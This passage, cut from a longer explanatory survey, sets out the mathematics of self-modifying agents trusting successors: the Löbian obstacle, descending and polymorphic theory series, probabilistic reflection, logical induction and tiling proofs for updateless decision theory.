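A1 also cannot build a successor with a stronger theory, which is awkward for a self-improving agent that would like its successors to reason better than it does. Suppose that T′ has all of T's axioms and some extra ones, and that T can prove this. Every proof in T is then also a proof in T′, so if T could prove that T′ is sound, it could prove that T is sound too. Some ways around the obstacle use theories for which T cannot prove that T′ contains all of T's axioms.

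So each agent in the line has to use a weaker theory than the one before, and the line ends when the agents run out of theories. Fallenstein and Soares gave an example in which T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before. An agent that begins with T₇ can build one that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite. It could still prove that 2 and 6 are the right numbers and write them in the registers, but it could not hand the task to an agent like itself.

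The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. Every way of playing eventually kills the hydra, however tall it is. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular height, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all heights. Adding the soundness schema makes that proof easy, because Peano arithmetic can show that it has a proof for each height, and the schema lets us conclude that what these proofs establish is true. So if an agent that uses the stronger theory builds a successor that uses plain Peano arithmetic, the successor cannot prove everything the agent can.

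Starting from an infinitely high level doesn't stop the agents from running out of levels. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with *ordinals*. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The theory T+ω combines the axioms of T+1, T+2 and every other finite level. An agent that uses it can prove that T+n is sound for any finite n, so its successor could use even T+1,000,000,000,000. But by Löb's theorem the agent cannot prove that T+ω itself is sound, so its successor has to use a finite level, and the levels count down from there as before.

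Starting at T+(ω+2) gives the agents only two more steps. Their levels might run ω+2, ω+1, ω, 1,000,000, 999,999 and so on down to 0. A higher starting ordinal lets the count restart from a new finite number more often, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. So wherever the first agent starts, one of its descendants will have no lower level left to trust.

People seem to climb this ladder without difficulty. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel observed that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something that does not follow from the axioms. We can add their consistency as a new axiom and repeat this through the ordinals until the language can no longer express the combined theory. But extending a theory from outside does not help the agents, because each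 has one particular theory and has to choose a weaker one for its successor.

An agent in this framework uses up levels even when it isn't rewriting itself, so even a very long finite chain can run out quickly. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the program unchanged as a choice about what the next version should be, so an agent has to justify that choice too if it is to keep relying on its own later proofs. A builder could start an agent at T+1,000,000,000, but if the agent made a thousand such decisions a second, the billion levels would last less than twelve days. Fallenstein and Soares did not find the descending chain "particularly satisfactory", though they thought it might lead to better ideas.

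### The principles behind the obstacle

The obstacle arises because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted their agents to satisfy several principles at once. Each is reasonable by itself, and giving up any one of them makes the register problem easy.

The *Vingean principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent cannot foresee exactly what a smarter successor will do. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a survey of this research by Fallenstein and Soares, an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as intelligent as they are. An agent therefore has to reason about smarter successors in general terms. In the formalism, A1 may prove statements that begin "for every action b" but may not work out in advance which action A0 will take. If it could, it would prove that A0 will write 2 and 6, check that they add up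 to 8 and multiply to 12, and build A0 without trusting any unseen proof. It would then have solved the problem itself and would not need A0.

This principle also explains why MIRI's researchers kept working with proofs even though they did not expect real agents to rely on them entirely. Proofs can establish general facts about a program without predicting what it will do, and Fallenstein and Soares considered them the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. They argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle. However, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*, work on logical agents, which reason by proof, "faced serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem". Agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle but have other problems.

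The *tiling principle* is that an agent should be able to approve successors much like itself. The agents in the descending chain follow the same rule, but each uses a weaker theory than the one before, so the chain cannot continue indefinitely. An agent that improves one part of its design will usually want to leave most of the rest alone. If it cannot approve an exact copy of itself, it will also have trouble approving a copy with one faster component, because it cannot approve the parts that stayed the same.

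The *naturalistic principle* is that an agent should regard itself as part of the world and judge building another agent as it would judge any other action. Many formal models instead draw a sharp line between the agent and its surroundings. One of the best known is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. It assumes that the agent's future versions will keep maximising expected utility.

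With such a line in place, A1 could use one rule for outward actions and another for changes to itself. It would have to prove that the numbers are right before writing to the registers, but before rewriting itself it would only have to prove that the new version will follow the same two rules. A1 could prove this by reading the new program, without having to conclude that the new version's proofs are true, so Löb's theorem would not block the rewrite.

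But the line between agent and world is hard to maintain. When an agent attaches a new processor to its computer, it turns part of its surroundings into part of itself. An agent might eventually run on many separate machines, with no single part that is "the agent". If the rules forbid some internal change, the agent can build an outside device with the same effect. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore kept a single rule for all actions, and looked for theories that would let an agent trust an equal without proving its own soundness.

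## Which proof-based designs get round the obstacle, and at what cost?

Several designs let an agent approve an endless line of successors without giving each one a much weaker theory. But some of these agents hold false beliefs, and others either can trust their successors only about certain kinds of goal or need very strong assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper asked for more than an endless line of successors. It set out four requirements:

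- *Indefinitely tiling trust.* Each agent can approve a successor, without limit, and the strength of the agents' theories never falls below some fixed level.
- *Reflectively coherent quantified belief.* If an agent proves that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, it also proves the single statement "φ(n) for every n".
- *Reflective trust.* An agent that knows it could prove a claim can act on the claim without writing out the proof, which might be astronomically long.
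- *Naturalistic trust.* An agent can accept a claim because a reliable reasoner in its surroundings has proved it. If it builds an assistant that uses its own axioms, it doesn't have to recheck every line the assistant produces.

The paper's constructions meet the requirement that trust tile indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also asked whether a theory could have reflectively coherent quantified belief. The mathematician Nik Weaver proved in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that no consistent theory can have this property if it includes Peano arithmetic and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms.

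For a theory S, let φ(n) state that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that every φ(n) is provable in S. If n codes no proof of 0 = 1, a mechanical check confirms this and amounts to a proof of φ(n). If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). A theory with reflectively coherent quantified belief would then conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

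The constructions do not fully achieve reflective or naturalistic trust either. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent still cannot always infer A from "my theory proves A".

### An endless series of theories

The chain of theories from T₇ down to T₀ runs out at T₀. Suppose we instead number the theories upwards from T₀ without end, and let each Tₙ consist of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. No theory includes its own soundness schema, so the series seems to avoid Löb's theorem.

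In fact, every theory in the series is inconsistent. Let I be the statement "every theory in the series is inconsistent", and consider this argument:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves I.
2. Every Tₙ includes Peano arithmetic, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because this follows from the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
4. Every Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, which is what I states.

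Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem it then proves I, and since Peano arithmetic is sound, I is true.

Herreshoff repaired the series by making the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) state that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZFC. The axioms that Tₙ adds to Peano arithmetic now have this form:

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

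The condition doesn't hinder the agents. An agent that uses T₅ can decode the number 5, see that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and so obtain the whole soundness schema for T₆. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ψ(n) is true for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent, and even ZFC, which is much stronger, cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot establish line 3 for every n at once, and the argument for I fails.

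The proof that the repaired series is consistent assumes that ZFC is consistent. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. Then at least one of its axioms would be false, and it would have to be one of the conditional axioms, since the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true. Such an axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves something false. T₁ would then also have a false axiom, so ψ(1) would be true and T₂ would prove something false, and so on. An inconsistency in T₀ would thus make ψ(n) true for every n, which implies that ZFC is consistent. This argument can be formalized in ZFC. If T₀ did prove a contradiction, ZFC would prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC itself is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

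As a strange side effect of the repair, T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ψ(n) were true for every n, the condition would make no difference and the theories would trust one another as fully as before, which leads to a contradiction by a variant of the earlier argument. T₀ can prove this, so it also proves that ψ(n) is false for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent.

An agent that uses T₀ can confirm that any particular number does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, yet it remains certain that some number does. Suppose someone offers it either $20 now or $1,000 when a computer search finds a contradiction in ZFC. The agent can prove that the search will succeed, so unless it minds waiting, it will choose the $1,000 and never receive it.

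### Too much trust in later selves

The procrastination paradox shows why the false belief about ZFC is more than an accident of the condition Herreshoff chose. In the paradox, an agent keeps leaving a button for its later self to press. In the formal version by Fallenstein and Soares, pressing the button has a utility of 1. Waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does at the next step, when it faces the same choice. The agent presses the button by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good.

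Suppose first that the agent's theory T includes T's own soundness schema, which states that whatever T proves is true. The agent can then turn the informal argument for waiting into a proof. If it presses the button at the next step, waiting now has a utility of 1. If it waits again, it will have found a proof in T that waiting has a utility of at least 1, and by the schema this is true. Waiting is therefore at least as good as pressing, so the agent waits at every step.

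The agents in Herreshoff's series can make the same mistake, even though none of their theories includes its own soundness schema. Suppose the agent at step n uses Tₙ and waits if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button. It knows that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that an agent after that will press it. Since Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, the agent concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, and it waits. Every agent in the series reasons this way, so none of them presses the button.

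Every theory in the series has then proved something false. The theories can still be consistent, because "someone will press the button eventually" sets no deadline, so no finite number of observations can refute it. The same reasoning applies to any endless series in which each theory fully trusts the next and can describe the agents that use it.

A sound theory rules out this mistake. If an agent waits only when a sound theory proves that someone will press the button, then someone will. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described an endless series of sound theories. It came out of work with the computer scientist Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory consists of Peano arithmetic and one further axiom:

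ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

If ZFC is consistent, so is every theory in the series. The added axioms are then true, and the theories are sound. But each agent trusts its successor less, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, but not that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

Consistency is still enough for statements of the form "every number has property P", where a machine can check whether any given number has P. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this form, some number would lack P. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that this number lacks P, because a machine can check it, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. An agent that knows Tₙ₊₁ is consistent can therefore believe any statement of this form that its successor proves.

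Fallenstein gave "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal of the right form. If the world is computable, a machine can check whether it still exists at any given time, and the goal requires that it exist at every time. "Press the button eventually" has the wrong form because it requires only that the button be pressed at some time. The agents cannot trust their successors' proofs that such a time exists, which is also why they don't procrastinate.

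The limit is less severe than it looks, because Fallenstein and Soares showed that many comparisons of expected utility can be put in the required form. The utility at each step must be computable and lie between 0 and 1, and later steps must count for less. To show that a new plan is at least as good as its default, an agent can prove that, wherever we stop counting for each plan, the new plan's utility so far plus the most it could still add is at least the default's utility so far. A machine can check this for any pair of stopping points. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after the first ten steps can contribute at most about 3.5 of the maximum total of 10.

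The theories in this series get weaker, since each proves the consistency of the next and the next cannot prove its own. But logicians measure the strength of a theory with an ordinal, and this ordinal never rises along the series. A sequence of ordinals cannot fall infinitely often, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. An agent that starts beyond that point can have an endless line of successors equally strong by this measure.

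### A theory with an unknown number

Fallenstein's other approach, *parametric polymorphism*, appeared in the 2013 paper and lets an agent and its successor use exactly the same theory. The theory, Tκ, adds to Peano arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number. For every formula φ it also has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

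Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in Tκ that the action is safe for the next κ steps, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule. Since the successor will act only on such a proof, the axiom lets the first agent conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough, because building the successor takes one step. If κ is 10, the first agent needs ten safe steps, and it gets one from building the successor and nine from the successor's action. If κ is 0, no steps need to be proved safe. The agent can therefore prove that building the successor is safe for κ steps, and the successor can justify its own successor in the same way.

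We can show that Tκ is sound by induction on the value of κ:

1. Let κ be 0. The added axioms are all true, because they apply only when κ is positive.
2. Suppose the axioms are all true when κ is n. Everything Tκ proves is then true when κ is n.
3. Let κ be n + 1. The axioms now state that whatever Tκ proves is true with n in place of κ, which we have just established. The axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1.

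Everything Tκ proves is therefore true whichever whole number κ stands for. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because Tκ cannot prove that κ is positive, so it never proves unconditionally that what it proves is true.

We can see from outside that the agents' proofs hold for every value of κ, so their actions are safe for any number of steps. The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. Each cares about the next κ steps without knowing what κ is, and it cannot rule out that κ is 0, in which case any action satisfies its rule. An agent using Tκ has no false beliefs about set theory, but it is hard to say what κ would mean to a rational agent, or why the agent should want safety for exactly κ steps.

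Weaver called the two constructions in the 2013 paper clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor". He wrote that this was probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem.

### Changing the rule for acting

Another approach keeps an ordinary theory and changes what an agent must prove before it acts. One such rule, meant to let the agent accept proofs of proofs, allows an action if it is safe or if there is a proof that the rule allows it. This rule allows every action. By definition, if there is a proof that the rule allows an action, then the rule allows it. That is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the agent can prove that the rule allows any action. In the register task, it could write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000.

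The *split decision rule* in the 2013 paper avoids this by setting different requirements for outward actions and self-rewrites. An outward action must achieve the goal, but a rewrite only has to produce an agent that won't act without a proof that the same two-part rule allows the action. If we believe the theory is sound, we can infer that every outward action will achieve the goal, but the agent cannot infer this. The rule would also let an agent rewrite itself forever without acting in the world, since each new version only has to obey the rule.

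The design avoids the Löbian obstacle only because its rule sets a lower standard for self-modification than for other actions. If the agent builds a separate machine instead of rewriting itself, that counts as an outward action, so the agent must prove that the machine will achieve the goal, and the obstacle returns. Treating the two cases differently violates the naturalistic principle.

A similar arrangement could still be useful in engineering. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The system could accept any update that comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, as long as the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. The designers would then have to verify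 the proof checker and the soundness of its logic only once, but no update could improve the mechanism that approves updates.

Weaver changed both the theory and the rule. His theories add the term "assertible" for statements that we have a perfect rational justification for asserting. Their axioms include "if A is true, then A is assertible", but not the reverse. They also omit the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. With these restrictions, each theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If its arithmetical axioms are true, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

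The agent's rule then lets it act on "A is assertible" just as it would on A. When an assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of A, the agent concludes that A is assertible and acts without rechecking the proof. The axioms also let the agent infer "it is assertible that φ(n) for every n" from "φ(n) is assertible for every n". The agent can therefore act on the kind of general claim that reflectively coherent quantified belief was meant to supply, although it still cannot prove the claim itself.

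Giving a successor permission to act is harder, because the first agent must approve every decision the successor might make. Weaver suggested avoiding the problem by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. If the successor must act, he proposed another series of agents. The first may act if it proves that the goal's success is assertible κ₁ times over, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ layers. The second needs κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. From the second agent's proof, the first can conclude only that the result is assertible, which adds the one layer needed to reach κ₁. The first agent must also be able to prove that the second will act in some way.

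The series continues with κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No ordinary whole numbers can satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. But any finite set of them has a solution, so adding them all does not make the theory inconsistent. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. This leaves his agents with much the same puzzle as κ in parametric polymorphism.

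### Building a successor in an uncertain world

An agent with a suitable theory must still know that its action will produce the successor it intends. Fallenstein and Soares studied this problem in agents that are part of their environment. In their design, an untrusted component suggests alternatives to the agent's default policy, with proofs that they are at least as good, and a separate checker verifies the proofs.

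They proved that such an agent can approve a successor of the same kind if its theory T proves three things:

1. The action will install the successor's policy, apart from a known chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down.
2. If the successor always followed its own default, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's default.
3. The theory that the successor uses to check proofs is sound.

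Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, restated the proof for a causal graph, a diagram of which parts of a system influence which others. The agent is one point in the graph, and another point can become its successor if the agent's action determines what program runs there. At first, the agent has to prove that its action is certain to install the chosen program. Soares then relaxed this requirement to allow for cosmic rays, faulty parts or interference from other agents, so that the agent can compare its default with an average over the cases where the installation succeeds and fails.

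Suppose the agent's default has an expected utility of 10. Installing a successor has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case the successor's default is worth 12, and failure is worth 0. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8, so the agent can approve it. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the expected utility would be 9.6, which is too low for this proof.

Soares gave the example of Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can build other robots. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that it will succeed in programming another. The proof in his paper shows that chance failures during construction need not stop an agent from trusting its successors. But it still requires the first agent to prove that its successor's theory is sound, so it does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

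The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites itself when it can prove that this is better than continuing to search. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that such a machine cannot prove the soundness of a new version that uses the same theory. It also cannot show that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as before, even when the rewrite is obviously good. Because it cannot prove its own theory consistent, it cannot rule out that if it carries on, it will find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that some action is best. That action might happen to be the best one available, in which case no rewrite would do better.

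### A version in a proof assistant

In 2015 Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar tried out some of these ideas in HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Kumar and others had already described HOL within HOL4, so there were two copies of the logic, an outer one in which people write proofs and an inner one that those proofs are about.

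Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to show in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves a statement, the statement is true. Gödel's theorem implies that this requires an assumption inner HOL lacks. They assumed that there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set. They used it to build a model in which statements of inner HOL mean the same as their counterparts in outer HOL. Earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, so it is true in this one and therefore in outer HOL. Their software carries out the argument automatically for almost any given statement.

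This allows one act of trust, but a system that goes on replacing itself needs many. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method with *model polymorphism*, which uses a growing supply of large cardinals. Their operating system may now accept an update that changes the replacement mechanism. Before it installs a new version, it requires a proof of the following:

For every number t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then the new version and any versions it permits will behave safely for t updates.

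Suppose there are three nested cardinals. The original system can then trust a proof that used only two, so it can conclude that the version it installs will be safe for two more updates. Counting the installation itself, that makes three safe updates for three cardinals. The same argument works for every t, so the new version can use it to approve its own replacement. The designers must also verify directly that the original system behaves safely apart from its replacement mechanism.

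Here t replaces the κ of parametric polymorphism, but it is an ordinary variable, so the proof covers every number of updates at once. The method needs an unlimited supply of nested inaccessible cardinals instead of an unexplained constant. Fallenstein and Kumar noted that a model with this property exists if we add to ZFC the much stronger assumption that there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity. Set theorists often work with this assumption, but ZFC cannot prove it.

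According to MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, Fallenstein thought that studying only the mathematics might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The project did run into problems that the theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's own polymorphism, which lets a single definition apply to many types. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system to future work, and MIRI said their next goal was to make toy models of agents that reason with model polymorphism inside HOL.

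## Can an agent that reasons with probabilities trust its successor?

Most real decisions rest on probabilities, so an agent might avoid Löb's theorem by giving up proof and building a successor whenever the successor is likely enough to act well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this idea in 2013 and found that their arguments about proof-based agents do not apply to such an agent.

New facts can undermine a probability but not a proof. If a theory proves that every bridge of a certain design will hold, it still proves this after we add axioms about the soil or the weather. But a bridge may be 99 per cent likely to hold in general and only 50 per cent likely to hold on sand.

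When an agent delegates a decision, the other party's choice gives it new information. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, an action pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The agent acts whenever it expects more than $20. It has not seen the coin, so it expects $30 (the paper prints $25, apparently by mistake), and the action passes the test. But suppose one component of the agent has seen the coin and suggests the action only when the coin has landed tails. Each suggestion still passes the test, but the agent earns only $10.

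Suppose the threshold is $20 because the agent can always earn $20 by doing something else. If it ignored the component and always took the action, it would average $30. If it waits for the component's suggestions, it gets $10 on tails and $20 on heads, an average of $15, which is less than the $20 it would earn if it had never heard of the action. A component that suggested the action only on heads would raise the average to $35. The agent can tell the two components apart only by asking what the action is worth *given that this component suggested it*.

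An agent that relies on proofs doesn't need to consider who suggested an action or why. If a sound theory proves that the action will earn more than $20, it will. An agent that relies on probabilities, however, has to form beliefs about how its successor forms beliefs. If the successor is a copy, the agent needs beliefs about its own probabilities, and such beliefs lead to paradoxes of their own.

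### Knowing one's own probabilities

A reasoner that always knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign one to the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%". If it assigns a probability below 30%, it knows that the sentence is true and should assign 100%. If it assigns 30% or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should assign 0%.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their system obeys the following principle for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

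If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of any true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two bounds, however close together they are, but it can be uncertain of the exact value. For example, it can give the troublesome sentence a probability of exactly 30 per cent and be certain that this probability lies between 29.999 and 30.001 per cent, yet assign a 30 per cent chance to its being slightly below 30 per cent. That matches the probability it gives the sentence itself, so the paradox disappears.

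Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that such a system exists. Roughly, each assignment of probabilities determines which assignments would describe it correctly, and the theorem guarantees that at least one assignment describes itself correctly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem, which rules out a formal language that defines truth for its own sentences.

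But the result did not show that an agent could safely modify itself. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and nobody had worked through how an agent would use them to approve a successor. The principle also puts no useful limits on what an agent believes about an action it is certain not to take. An agent might choose $5 over $10 because it believes it would get nothing if it reached for the $10. It would never reach for the $10, so it would never discover the mistake.

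Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later developed *reflective oracles*, which let agents hold probabilistic beliefs about agents as complex as themselves. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) explains that this approach assumes a kind of computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Such a computer does not appear feasible. A tiling result built on these oracles would also violate the Vingean principle, because the agent could foresee everything its successor will do.

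### Why Löb's theorem does not bind probabilities

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, checked whether Löb's theorem has a probabilistic version. He replaced "A has a proof" with "I give A a probability of at least 90 per cent", or some other threshold. If the theorem still held, a system could prove "if I am at least 90 per cent sure of A, then A is true" only when it could prove A.

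This is false for any system of the right kind that can prove that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Let A be 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can also prove that it gives the negation a probability close to 1, and therefore that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90 per cent. A conditional whose first half is false is true, so the system can prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1" without proving that 0 = 1. A consistent proof-based theory cannot do the same, because it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

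Löb's own argument fails with probabilities because the step from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable" loses a little precision. A system that is 90 per cent sure of S can be certain only that it is, say, at least 89.999 per cent sure. The argument then shows that A follows if the system is slightly more than 90 per cent sure of S. But the self-referential sentence S reads "if you are at least 90 per cent sure of me, then A", so exactly 90 per cent would have to be enough. We can make the gap as small as we like, but we cannot eliminate it.

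Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle but does not give an agent a reason to trust its successor. As Demski and colleagues point out, he did not prove that any probabilistic agent would approve a successor like itself. The agent in the coin example loses money even though Löb's theorem poses no problem for it.

### Trust in later beliefs

An agent also needs a way to form reasonable beliefs about calculations it has not finished. For example, nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, but a sensible person would give it about a 10 per cent chance of being 7. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

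Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor gave a general method in *Logical Induction* (2016). It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, and traders buy and sell at them. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the defining condition is that no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit. Polynomial time is the usual standard for efficient computation.

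Any reasoner that meets this condition, called a *logical inductor*, comes to trust its later beliefs in two respects. One is that it does not expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction:

today's probability of φ ≈ today's expectation of the later probability of φ

Suppose the price for the digit of pi is 10 cents today, and the reasoner persistently expects such prices to average 20 cents next month. A trader could buy shares now, sell them next month and repeat this with other digits. Since no efficient trader can profit without limit, such a pattern cannot last.

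The other result, which Garrabrant and his co-authors called *self-trust*, concerns what the reasoner believes on the assumption that its later self holds some opinion:

today's probability of φ, given that the later probability of φ is above p, is approximately p or more

If the reasoner learns only that next month it will be more than 90 per cent sure the digit is 7, it should already be about 90 per cent sure or more. It can defer to its later self without knowing how that self will reach the conclusion, as the Vingean principle requires. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, for the same reason that the 2013 system knows its probabilities only to within a margin.

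These guarantees hold in the limit as the number of days grows, and they do not include a day by which the approximation will be good. According to Demski and colleagues, a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything early on.

Perfect trust in a successor's beliefs is not enough to justify building it. The harmful component in the coin example always knows how the coin landed, but it acts on that knowledge in a harmful way. A tiling result also requires knowing how the successor turns beliefs into actions, and whether the first agent would want it to act that way.

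Sharing both beliefs and a goal is not enough for an agent to trust its successor either. In a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, and one that would refuse can expect nothing. After the coin lands heads, paying just costs the agent $10.

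An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, it would therefore like to rewrite itself so that it pays. It fully trusts its later self's belief that the coin landed heads, because that belief will be true, but it doesn't want its later self to act on the belief in the usual way.

### Trust in later decisions

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays the $10. In 2025, Demski and colleagues gave what they believed were the first published proofs that such agents tile under certain assumptions.

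They define trust as follows: an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify the later one, it does not prefer to. This trust depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later self, and so has no motive to change them. The definition of trust also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI system, or an AI system deciding whether to let people change it.

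Some of the agent's actions are self-modifications, which determine what it will do after a later observation. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron, or make the same movements without rewiring anything. A policy that contains self-modifications has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without them.

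Dai proposed two versions of the theory, which differ in what the agent chooses:

- UDT 1.0 takes one observation at a time and chooses the action a that maximises the expected utility given "I take a when I observe this".
- UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy π, the one that maximises the expected utility given "my policy is π".

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both calculate expected utility with the agent's original probabilities, but they can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it assigns probability q to its other press being green, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is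 below one third.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that the world is *fair*, meaning that a policy's utility is determined by its effective policy. In a fair world, an agent can lose utility for walking east, since it can walk elsewhere, but not for running a program written in C++. Every policy with self-modifications then has an equally good counterpart without them, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

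This proof is too easy because UDT 1.1 settles every decision in one enormous calculation, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. Powerful agents cannot work that way, since they have to do new thinking when a new situation arises.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect. Demski and colleagues first proved that it tiles if the world is fair and the agent never faces problems like the one with the buttons. They were dissatisfied with this result too, because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In their main theorem, the agent reasons about its decision rule instead.

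Suppose a robot must cross a river this evening at one of two fords. This morning it could solder its circuits so that it will take the north ford. We want to show that this is no better than its best ordinary morning action. The proof compares a series of expected utilities:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot will take the north ford anyway. This is an assumption of *fine-grained fairness*.
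2. Pretending to solder and taking the north ford is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and a particular ford. This follows from the meaning of "best".
3. That combination is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action given that the robot takes "whichever ford belongs to the best combination", even if the robot has not yet worked out which ford that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *faith in joint argmax*, since "argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.
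4. The robot is certain that this ford is the one its usual rule will select in the evening. This is *action coordination*, which rules out trouble of the red-and-green kind.
5. The robot is also certain that it will follow its usual rule, by *knowledge of its decision procedure*. The condition about the evening therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action.

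Soldering is therefore worth at most as much as that action. The robot does not need to know which ford it will take, only what kind of rule it will use to choose, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. The theorem allows ties, so the robot might still modify itself, but only in ways it considers no worse.

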